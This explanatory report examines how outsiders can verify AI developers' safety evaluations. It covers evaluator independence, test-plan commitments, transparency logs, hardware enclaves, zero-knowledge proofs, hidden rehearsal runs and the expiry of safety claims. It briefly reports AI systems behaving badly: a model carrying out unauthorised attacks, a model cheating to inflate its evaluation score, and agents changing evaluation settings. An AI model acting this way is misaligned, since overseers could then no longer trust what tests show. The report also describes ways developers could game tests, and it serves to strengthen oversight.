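The board has also had trouble with its own staff. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for using leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Rechecks deter false reports only if auditors don't know which reports the overseer will pick.

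#### An industry standards body

The White House would prefer the industry to find ways to police itself, according to Curi, and Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look. But they also share an interest in lenient rules, and none wants to reveal its secrets to a competitor. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the strongest motive to find faults, but would also be the most reluctant to reveal their secrets to each other.

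The rules for web certificates also come from an industry body, but browser makers vote in it alongside CAs, and a browser maker can drop a CA without the others' permission. An AI standards body made up only of developers would have no member with that kind of power. Insurers and large customers would be better placed to push for strict rules, since they lose money when an evaluation is wrong.

#### Government institutes

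A government institute does not need a developer's fees, so it can risk displeasing one. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than older models, which conflicted with OpenAI's own account. But an institute that depends on developers for access to models before release still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Governments also have their own interests. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. If staff at a US institute found an American model too dangerous to release, they would have to give their own president unwelcome news. A foreign institute would not have that problem, though it might favour its own country's companies.

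#### Several evaluators at once

With several evaluators, readers do not have to trust any one of them completely. If two evaluators each wrongly clear 20% of unsafe models, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly clear only 4%. But suppose half of each evaluator's mistakes come from a shared cause, such as a misleading document from the developer. Both will then clear about 11% of unsafe models, and adding more evaluators with the same blind spot cannot bring that below 10%.

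Evaluators with different weaknesses are more useful together than evaluators with the same background. METR has social ties to Anthropic and Accenture has business ties to it, so these ties are unlikely to lead them to make identical mistakes. METR and the UK institute are less separate than they look, because the institute is one of METR's donors and the two work together.

A developer could also exploit having several evaluators by publishing only the most favourable report. If three independent evaluators each wrongly clear 20% of unsafe models, the chance that all three will clear a given unsafe model is less than 1%, but the chance that at least one will is 49%. A reader who sees one favourable report needs to know how many evaluators the developer engaged and what the others found.

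## Cryptographic and hardware proof of an evaluation

Readers would have to take less on trust if a developer fixed its test plan before testing and then proved that it had followed the plan. Fixing the plan cryptographically takes little computing, but proving that the developer followed it takes special hardware or far more computing. Even then, the proof doesn't show whether the developer ran other tests that it never mentioned.

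### Committing to a plan before the test

A commitment is a published hash that fixes a file without revealing it. If a developer publishes the hash of its test plan in March and the plan in June, anyone can hash the June file and check whether the two hashes match. With a sound hashing method, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash.

In the hacking example, the plan could contain:

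- hashes of the model's weights, the 100 tasks and the harness
- the token budget for each attempt
- the number of runs, and the rule for discarding a faulty one
- the threshold of 50
- a long random number

The random number is needed because a hash hides only an input that nobody can guess. If the developer hashed the threshold alone, a rival could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched.

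The developer sends the plan's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. After the test, the developer publishes the plan along with the result. An insurer can then check four things:

1. The service's signature fits, and its time is earlier than the reported date of the test.
2. The published plan has the hash that the service signed.
3. The report uses the threshold, budget and number of runs in the plan.
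4. The tasks and harness match their hashes, if the developer is willing to share them.

A developer that scored 52 and then raised its threshold to 60 would fail the third check. The insurer cannot check the weights because the developer won't hand them over, but an evaluator working inside the company might be able to.

A commitment therefore lets others check whether the plan has changed, but it does not show that the test came after the plan. The timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain time, and the developer may have run the whole test the day before. The developer could also timestamp three plans, with thresholds of 40, 50 and 60, and later reveal whichever one suits the score. The service would have seen only hashes, which do not reveal what the plans say, and the insurer would see the chosen plan with no sign of the other two.

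The insurer also has to trust the timestamping service, which could backdate a hash, as WoSign did with its certificates. Using several services makes backdating harder. A public log makes it harder still and exposes the spare plans.

### Transparency logs

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar attack. Certificate authorities send new certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps. The major browsers now reject certificates without these timestamps, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates in their names. If browsers had required logging in 2011, DigiNotar's attackers would have had to record their false Google certificate in a public log, where Google could have seen it.

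A log is useful only if its operator cannot quietly change or remove an entry, so the operator stores the entries in a tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree. Suppose a log of test plans has eight entries, A to H:

1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D, E and F, and G and H. That leaves four hashes.
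3. It pairs and hashes those four to get two, and then pairs and hashes the two to get one, the root.

The operator signs and publishes the root. If the operator later changed entry C, C's hash would change, and so would every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of D, the one that covers A and B, and the one that covers E to H. A reader hashes C, combines it with the other three in order, and compares the result with the signed root. A log of 16 entries would need four hashes, because each doubling adds one level to the tree. Since

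2^20 = 1,048,576

a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, so a reader never has to download the log. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, with new entries added only at the end.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, showing a regulator one with all three of the developer's plans and the insurer one with only the plan that has a threshold of 60. Each tree would have a validly signed root, and every proof would work within its own tree. Neither the regulator nor the insurer would notice unless they compared roots. Two different signed roots for the same moment would prove that the operator cheated. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs, so no single operator has to be honest, but some readers still have to compare roots.

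With a log of test plans, the insurer would find three plans and ask about the other two. The FDA's list of drug trials serves the same purpose. A log therefore helps show whether anything was left out, but only among the tests the developer entered.

### Hardware attestation

A committed plan shows what a developer said it would do, and the computer that ran the test can provide evidence of what the developer actually did.

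Some processors can run software in a sealed area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The chip also hashes the enclave's software and signs the hash with a private key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. Security engineers call this attestation, but it is narrower than attestation in the ISO/IEC sense, because the signed statement identifies the code that ran without showing that anyone reviewed whether that code is a good test.

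Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI evaluations:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a fresh key pair. The chip signs a statement of which software is running and which public key belongs to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check that statement. The developer then encrypts its weights with a key that only the enclave can recover, and the auditor does the same with the test.
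4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions.
5. The signed statement goes into a transparency log.
6. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave checks that the weights it has loaded match the ones in the log, and stops if they do not.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, uses the term "verifiable clean room" for an evaluation that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. It is working on one with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank.

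An enclave can show that a result was obtained as described, and this covers the harness if the harness also runs inside the enclave. The sixth step helps show whether the result still applies, because a customer would learn if the developer had trained the model further since the test. In the insurer's case, that step would have revealed the difference between the March checkpoint and the June release.

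#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models, so they had to compress the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

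| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, a hacking attempt using 10 million tokens would take about two months. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with their own enclaves would cost only about five times as much as normal.

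The lower score in the enclave is a problem for safety tests. Compressing a model changes its weights and therefore its hash, so Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave do the compression and sign a statement linking the two versions. A reader can then be sure that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that it is equally capable. Here, compression and a shorter context (the text a model can take into account at once) together lowered the score by 7.5 percentage points. On a test of dangerous abilities, a similar drop could put a model below the threshold even though every signature is valid.

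An enclave that released only the total score would have signed METR's first, inflated estimate for GPT-5.4, because METR found the problem by examining how the model had succeeded. The auditor could put a second model inside the enclave to look for cheating, or have the enclave release the transcripts, if the developer agreed.

#### Trusting the chip's maker

An enclave's guarantee depends on trusting the manufacturer's key. In the prototype, the manufacturer was Amazon, which also owned the machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, adds that current enclaves give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This weakness matters more for AI evaluations than for most uses of enclaves, because the developer often keeps the chips in its own building and has a reason to tamper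 with them. The workshop report suggests casings that prevent or record tampering. Housing the chips in a neutral data centre would also help.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of being exploited through a flaw. A reader who accepts a result only if all three agree would be fooled about one time in 8,000, but the chance that at least one system leaks the weights or the questions is 14%.

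Model size is a further limit. According to the workshop report, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes of memory, and current enclaves generally cannot handle models that large in practice.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, which for a language model are the weights. It does not require trusting a chip's maker.

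It might seem that checking a computation should take as much work as doing it, but it can take far less. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, and test whether

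A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the test detects it at least half the time, so 20 rounds with fresh lists would miss an error less than one time in a million.

That checker can see A and B, whereas a zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights hidden. The developer first commits to the weights, then answers random checks about the committed numbers without revealing anything else. Most of this work uses zkSNARKs, a type of proof that packs the answers into a single file. Hashes of the developer's earlier answers determine the later checks, so the developer cannot choose easy ones, and anyone can verify the file without contacting the developer.

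#### From small models to FlashProve

In 2024, Tobin South and others proposed using zkSNARKs for evaluations. A developer would publish a score with a proof that it came from secret weights the developer had committed to. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that this approach was orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge checks were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally, which ruled them out for large models.

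In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Another system, VerInf, had already produced a proof for the same model.

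| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 requests |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds |

The VerInf figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), which cautions that the two teams used different hardware and set up the task differently. VerInf ran on a desktop machine and FlashProve on a data-centre GPU, so better methods explain only part of the difference.

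FlashProve works in two stages, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The provider first computes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, and then produces a proof for each request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Checking a proof requires only an ordinary processor.

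Proving the answers to a short quiz is already practical. If each question and its answer together filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request, one GPU could prove 500 of these pairs in about 80 minutes, and an insurer could check the proofs in under two and a half hours. But a hacking attempt allowed up to 10 million tokens could be nearly 10,000 times as long as that limit, so FlashProve cannot yet prove the tests that matter most for safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress".

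*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, and a rate of 1,855 tokens a minute with the work spread over several machines. The start-up Attestable announced 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks, so the reported speed was itself self-attested.

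#### What a proof leaves out

A proof like FlashProve's shows that certain weights produced a certain reply to a certain prompt. In a hacking test, most of the prompt is output from the practice network the model is attacking. A developer could tell the model that a successful command had failed, and the proof of the model's next reply would still be valid. To prevent this, an outsider would need to run the network, or the developer would need to prove the network's output as well. An enclave that contains both the model and the network also avoids the problem.

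For evaluators, the more immediate use is to confirm that customers get the model that was tested, which Pogorelec notes evaluators currently cannot do. Like the enclave's check on the loaded weights, this helps show whether a result still applies.

FlashProve requires readers to trust software, but not a hardware maker. Anthropic used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that a slow version of FlashProve's verifier accepts only statements covered by its security theorem. A faster verifier for daily use agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

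### Rerunning a sample

A method that needs less computing power is for an outsider to repeat some of the computation. In *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it answers. A checker with the same weights can rerun the prompt and compare fingerprints, which reveals whether the provider used a different model. If a developer altered 20 of the 1,000 replies in a test, a checker who reran a random 10% of the replies would have an 88% chance of finding at least one altered reply.

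The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype that handles these differences. The larger obstacle is that the checker needs the weights. The developer has to trust the checker not to leak them, and readers have to trust the checker to report the rerun's results accurately.

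The table sets out what each method can establish. A developer's signature already covers who stated the result, so that question is not included.

| Method | Questions it helps answer | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped commitment | Is it unchanged? | The timestamping service |
| Transparency log | Is it unchanged? Is anything left out, among the tests entered? | Enough readers to compare roots |
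| Hardware attestation | Was it obtained as described? Does it still apply? | The chip's maker and whoever guards the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Was it obtained as described, as far as the model's replies go? Does it still apply? | The people who wrote and checked the software, and whoever supplies the prompts |
| Rerunning a sample | Was it obtained as described? | The person who holds the weights |

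None of them answers whether the test measures what it claims to. An enclave will sign the score of a broken test too.

### Runs made elsewhere

Certificate Transparency works because a certificate is useless until its holder shows it to a browser, and browsers refuse certificates not in the logs. But a developer can learn from a test run without showing it to anybody, so refusing to accept unlogged runs does not make them useless to the developer.

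Consider again the model that truly solves 25% of tasks, and that counts as safe only if it scores under 20 out of 100. The developer commits to a single official run, logs the plan, uses an enclave and publishes the score whatever it is. But before doing any of this, it tests the model in private. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of a wrong pass depends on what it does there:

| Private preparation | Chance that the official run is a pass |
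|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Ten rehearsals, then an official run with new random numbers | 10% |
| Ten rehearsals, then an exact repeat of the lowest | 65% |
| A search for a plainer harness, in which the model solves only 15% | 89% |

The second row shows that commitments prevent the developer from benefiting from chance by hiding runs, because a lucky low score in a rehearsal does not carry over to a fresh run.

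The developer can benefit in the third row because language models usually choose each token partly at random, using random numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer picks the seed and can reproduce everything else, it can replay the rehearsal that gave the best result. The plan, the log and the enclave's statement would all still be valid. To prevent this, the plan could require the seed to come from a public lottery draw held after the developer has committed.

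A lottery does not help in the fourth row, where the developer has committed to a weak harness and used exactly that harness. If the plan becomes public, critics can see that the harness lacks, say, a tool for keeping notes, but not that the developer tried nine others and the model did better in all of them. The same applies to a search among checkpoints, unless the developer must also prove that the checkpoint it tested is the one it sells.

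### Secret tests used once

If an outsider writes the tasks and keeps them secret until the official run, the developer cannot rehearse them or replay a lucky run. The developer could still use public tasks of the same type to find a harness in which its model does badly, so the outsider should also choose the harness.

The test also has to run where the developer cannot read the tasks. If the outsider sends them through the developer's ordinary service, they pass through the developer's computers, where staff could copy them. A clean room like the one Tinfoil describes would prevent this, if the model is small enough to fit in it.

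"Once" has to mean that each developer gets one attempt and each task is used one time. If the outsider let a developer submit ten checkpoints and told it all ten scores, the developer could release the checkpoint with the lowest score, which is again picking the best of ten. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommended for Chatbot Arena, would solve this.

Besides keeping the test secret, using it only once lets readers inspect it later. The outsider can publish a hash of the tasks before the test and the tasks themselves afterwards. Readers can then look for missing files or shortcuts in the tasks and confirm that the outsider did not swap them, which they cannot do with a test that stays secret for years.

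However, Zero Energy took five months to build, so discarding a network like it after testing one model would be very wasteful. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a threshold of 50 may mean something different from one set to the next. The outsider could include a few tasks from earlier sets to compare difficulty, but those tasks would then be used more than once.

Everyone has to trust the holder of the tasks to write good ones and not leak them. If the holder leaked them to a developer as a favour, the leak would be hard to detect, because a model that has practised on the tasks just looks more capable. A developer that wants a low score could use the leaked tasks to find out in advance which of its harnesses would produce a low score.

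### Accounting for all the computing

The other way to deal with hidden runs is to account for everything the developer's computers do. Most work on this aims to let rival countries check that neither is secretly training a powerful model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a rule that would also help with evaluations. Developers would give at least one independent body hashes, but not the files, of every checkpoint, the harnesses and anything else they use for elicitation.

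Under that rule, a developer that tried ten harnesses would have all ten on record only if it declared them all. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that checks on declared computing need to be paired with measures to account for undeclared computing.

Undeclared tests are harder to detect than undeclared training because they use far less computing. Suppose a developer's data centres process a trillion tokens a day. One run of 100 hacking tasks, at 10 million tokens each, uses a billion tokens, or 0.1% of a day's work. Even if an inspector could account for 99% of the computing, the remaining 1% would be enough for ten hidden runs every day. Training a leading model uses a large number of chips for weeks, so a rough measurement may be enough to reveal it. Sensors that record power use, which the AViD workshop also discussed, give only noisy,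 coarse measurements.

The developer could also hide a test among declared work. A hacking test uses the hardware in much the same way as a customer using the model for security work. To learn what each request was for, an inspector would have to read a great deal of private text or trust software to sort it. The developer could instead run the test on computers rented from somebody else.

The tools cannot yet be deployed, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field by a self-described non-expert. Brundage and colleagues likewise considered their two highest AI Assurance Levels not yet feasible.

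In a more modest system that could work sooner, a developer's testing software would automatically send a hash of every run's settings and score to an outside log as soon as the run ended. A team that selected results in good faith would then leave every run on record, including the scores from before any repairs, which a reviewer needs to apply METR's rule on repeated runs. The developer's AI agents would also have to have no access to the log, since some of OpenAI's agents have changed evaluation settings.

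Staff could still bypass the software to hide a run, but they would have to do it on purpose, whereas people can select which runs to report in good faith. Any colleague who noticed the missing entry could report it.

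## Expiry and withdrawal of a safety claim

Even a complete and honest record of a developer's tests describes only the models tested. If a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks in March, that will remain true, but an insurer wants to know what its client's model can do today, and the March score may no longer show that.

### What makes a result out of date

If the developer used the score of 40 to argue that the model posed a low risk of hacking, any of four events could undermine the argument.

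| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| Model update | The developer trains the model further, and it would now solve 55 tasks |
| New harness or tool | A customer connects the model to a network scanner that the test did not include |
| Changed safeguards | The developer relaxes a filter that blocked some hacking requests during the test |
| Wider access | The developer opens the model to everyone, after assessing the risk for 200 vetted companies |

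Wider access would not change the score, but the model's users would include more people who want to misuse it. Safeguards can matter even when the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more filters. An insurer would therefore learn little about Mythos from a reassuring test of Fable with its filters on.

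Some findings last longer than others. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested language models from five companies over 13 months for a bias toward elite education when judging pitches for new ventures. The bias appeared in all 16 rounds of testing, so a reader could expect the next version of a model to have it too. The exact size of the bias in one version is much less likely to carry over.

### Expiry dates and stated conditions

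A developer could put an expiry date on each result, but it would have to guess when the result will stop applying. Suppose each week there is a 5% chance of a change that makes a result obsolete. The chance that the result still applies after 12 weeks is 0.95^12, or about 54%. With a 12-week expiry date, almost half the developer's results would be obsolete before they expired. A shorter period would waste effort on retesting models that had not changed.

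A developer that chooses the date can also postpone it without testing anything, as the clinic did with its certificate. It has less freedom if it states the conditions under which the result holds, and others can check them. For the hacking score, the conditions might be:

- The weights match the hash published with the result.
- The model has no tools beyond those in the tested harness.
- The hacking filter is on for every user.
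- Only companies that have passed an identity check can use the model.

If the developer switched off the filter for some users, the evaluation result would lapse that day, whatever date was on the report. A customer could check that the filter was on for their own account by sending a harmless request that it should block. An enclave could check the weights, but only someone with access to the developer's records could check whether the filter was on for other users.

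Brundage and colleagues propose such a rule for outside audits. Auditors would state their assumptions, and a finding would lapse automatically once a key assumption failed. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would therefore monitor fast-changing parts of a system continuously, review major changes and serious incidents as they occurred, and examine slower-changing matters, such as safety culture, at regular intervals.

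The difficult part is making a safety claim lapse automatically. A browser needs only a clock to tell that a certificate has expired, but an auditor has to find out that a developer has changed something. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no contract in which a provider guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Providers stated notice periods elsewhere but could change them at any time, and they had not kept to the stated period in either of the two cases the study could check. They announced changes on websites, if at all, and not in the model's responses, so an auditor who watched only the responses could miss a change.

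The conditions must also separate important changes from trivial ones. One practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warned against reassessing a system after every minor change. That is sensible, but small changes add up. If each of ten updates let the model solve one more task, no single update would look important, but together they would take the model from 40 tasks to the threshold of 50. Each new version should therefore be compared with the version the developer fully tested, not the one just before it.

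In 2025, Anthropic argued that its low rating for sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Specifying the scope in advance lets a developer release a similar model without redoing the whole assessment, and gives critics a definite condition to check. But if the developer alone decides whether a new model falls within the scope, it still controls how long its claim lasts.

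### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. If a result has a 5% chance of ceasing to apply each week, as in the example, a result of that age would have about a 44% chance of still applying.

METR handled the delay by limiting its verdict to the models of 15 July and assessing October separately. Readers still have to extrapolate to November, but they know which date to extrapolate from. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that even the month between the cutoff and the report's publication now seems long, though he thinks it would have been fine a year earlier.

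#### Eleven months without a filter

The report also revealed a failure that no expiry date could have caught. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic began deploying models in May 2025 with classifiers, programs meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

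The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the requests that the classifiers should have caught.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
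| From contractors paid to try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming) | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

Staff read all 62 others and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

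That conclusion is plausible, but the search was weakest where an attacker had most reason to hide. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. If only one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 had about an 8% chance of including it.

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" without considering the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as "low". The February rating rested on a false assumption from the day Anthropic published it, so even a one-week expiry date would not have helped. A stated condition might have helped, because if Anthropic had written that the classifiers ran on all outside traffic, an evaluator could have sent a test request through a vendor's account and shown that they did not.

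#### Reworded thresholds

Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned models to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A developer that lets a rating lapse when it becomes less sure of it, without waiting for proof of danger, follows the spirit of Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

The same report shows how a developer can keep making a claim by changing its terms. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to withdraw its claim that the models were below the threshold.

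The new wording may be better. Mowshowitz considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that. He expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way around it. A reworded threshold should therefore end the old claim and start a new one, even if the developer still concludes that its model is "below the threshold".

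### Who can withdraw a safety claim

A CA can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example by adding it to a signed list that browsers check. This does not work for the clinic's self-signed certificate, because the clinic would have to sign the list with the same key, and a thief who had copied that key could sign a newer list that left the certificate off. The supplier can protect itself only by deleting the certificate from its own records, as browser makers did with DigiNotar's roots.

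The supplier should still act if it receives a notice, signed with the clinic's key, that the key is no longer safe. Either the clinic or a thief signed the notice, and in both cases the supplier should stop trusting the key. A developer's retraction of a reassuring claim is credible too, like any other admission against the developer's interest. But nobody can count on the clinic to send the notice or the developer to retract the claim.

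| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Correct the claim, restrict the model or switch it off | It may lose sales |
| An outside evaluator | Withdraw its own conclusion | The developer can go on making the claim |
| Customers | Stop using the model | They may not know that anything has changed |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or charge more | They have little independent evidence to go on |
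| Courts | Award damages or order a company to stop | Somebody has to sue, often after the harm |
| A regulator | Order the model off the market | It needs a law that lets it do so |

Developers sometimes correct their own safety claims. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its attempts to defeat its monitoring system had covered only one key component. This narrowed what the tests could support, and an outsider could hardly have known about the limitation. But Anthropic has given up its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed this among his criticisms of the company, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

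Evaluators can at least keep their own conclusions current. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it promised another review if later changes to the text materially affected its opinion. Insurers could put more pressure on developers, because many customers would hesitate to use a model that nobody would insure. But *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. Without one, insurers can't tell whether a safety claim is good or when to stop accepting it.

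Withdrawing a safety claim also has less effect than revoking a certificate. When a certificate authority revokes a bank's certificate, browsers that check for revocation refuse to connect. If an evaluator retracts its approval of a model, the model keeps running until someone stops it.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that developers act on bad results in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the researchers narrowed them down in two steps:

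1. They picked out 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.
2. They judged that 179 findings met criteria, fixed in advance, for a significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a public response from the company that was specific and in proportion to the problem. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access could count only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

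This does not mean that developers ignored 86% of the findings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, to avoid embarrassment or to avoid pointing attackers at users who still have the old version. It may include the fix in a general update without crediting anyone. If an evaluator warned the company privately before publishing, the fix may have come first. The 25 findings with a qualifying response are compatible with very different levels of real activity:

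| Share of fixes that companies announce and credit | Findings actually fixed | Findings not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 (14%) | 86% |
| 50% | 50 (28%) | 72% |
| 25% | 100 (56%) | 44% |
| 14% | 179 (100%) | 0% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the first and last rows, but the study cannot show where. A public response also does not prove that the fix worked.

An unannounced fix, however, has little value to a customer or insurer. Adverse findings go out of date too, and a customer who reads that a model helps with nerve agents needs to know whether it still does. Without an announcement, the customer may avoid a model that is now safe or assume that a problem has been fixed when it has not. In that sense the 86% figure measures the right thing, because it counts the findings after which outsiders could not see what had changed.

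The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action. The researchers recommend formal procedures, modelled on those in other industries, for developers to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes.

### Drug approvals and AI law

In the US, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The FDA can later withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, if there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The company can demand a hearing first. If the health secretary finds an imminent hazard to the public, the secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

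The ordinary procedure can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 on condition that its maker run a further trial. The trial found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the agency did not do so until April 2023.

| Law | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law | The FDA must approve the drug | The FDA can withdraw its approval |
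| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but need no approval | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must publish a safety framework | They must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and their risk assessments | The state can seek fines, for example for false statements |

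The EU's power comes closest to the FDA's. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the yearly audit in Illinois covers compliance with the law's requirements. A private auditor may find that a company has ignored its own framework, but the auditor's report cannot take a model off the market.

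The laws also differ in what happens when evidence is missing. The FDA does not approve a drug if the company never runs a safety trial, whereas an AI developer can normally release a model without running a particular test, and a regulator that wants to stop the release has to justify doing so. An approval system would hold back a model whose developer had not reported the required evidence, and readers would not have to guess what the omission meant.

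#### Proposals for a power to block

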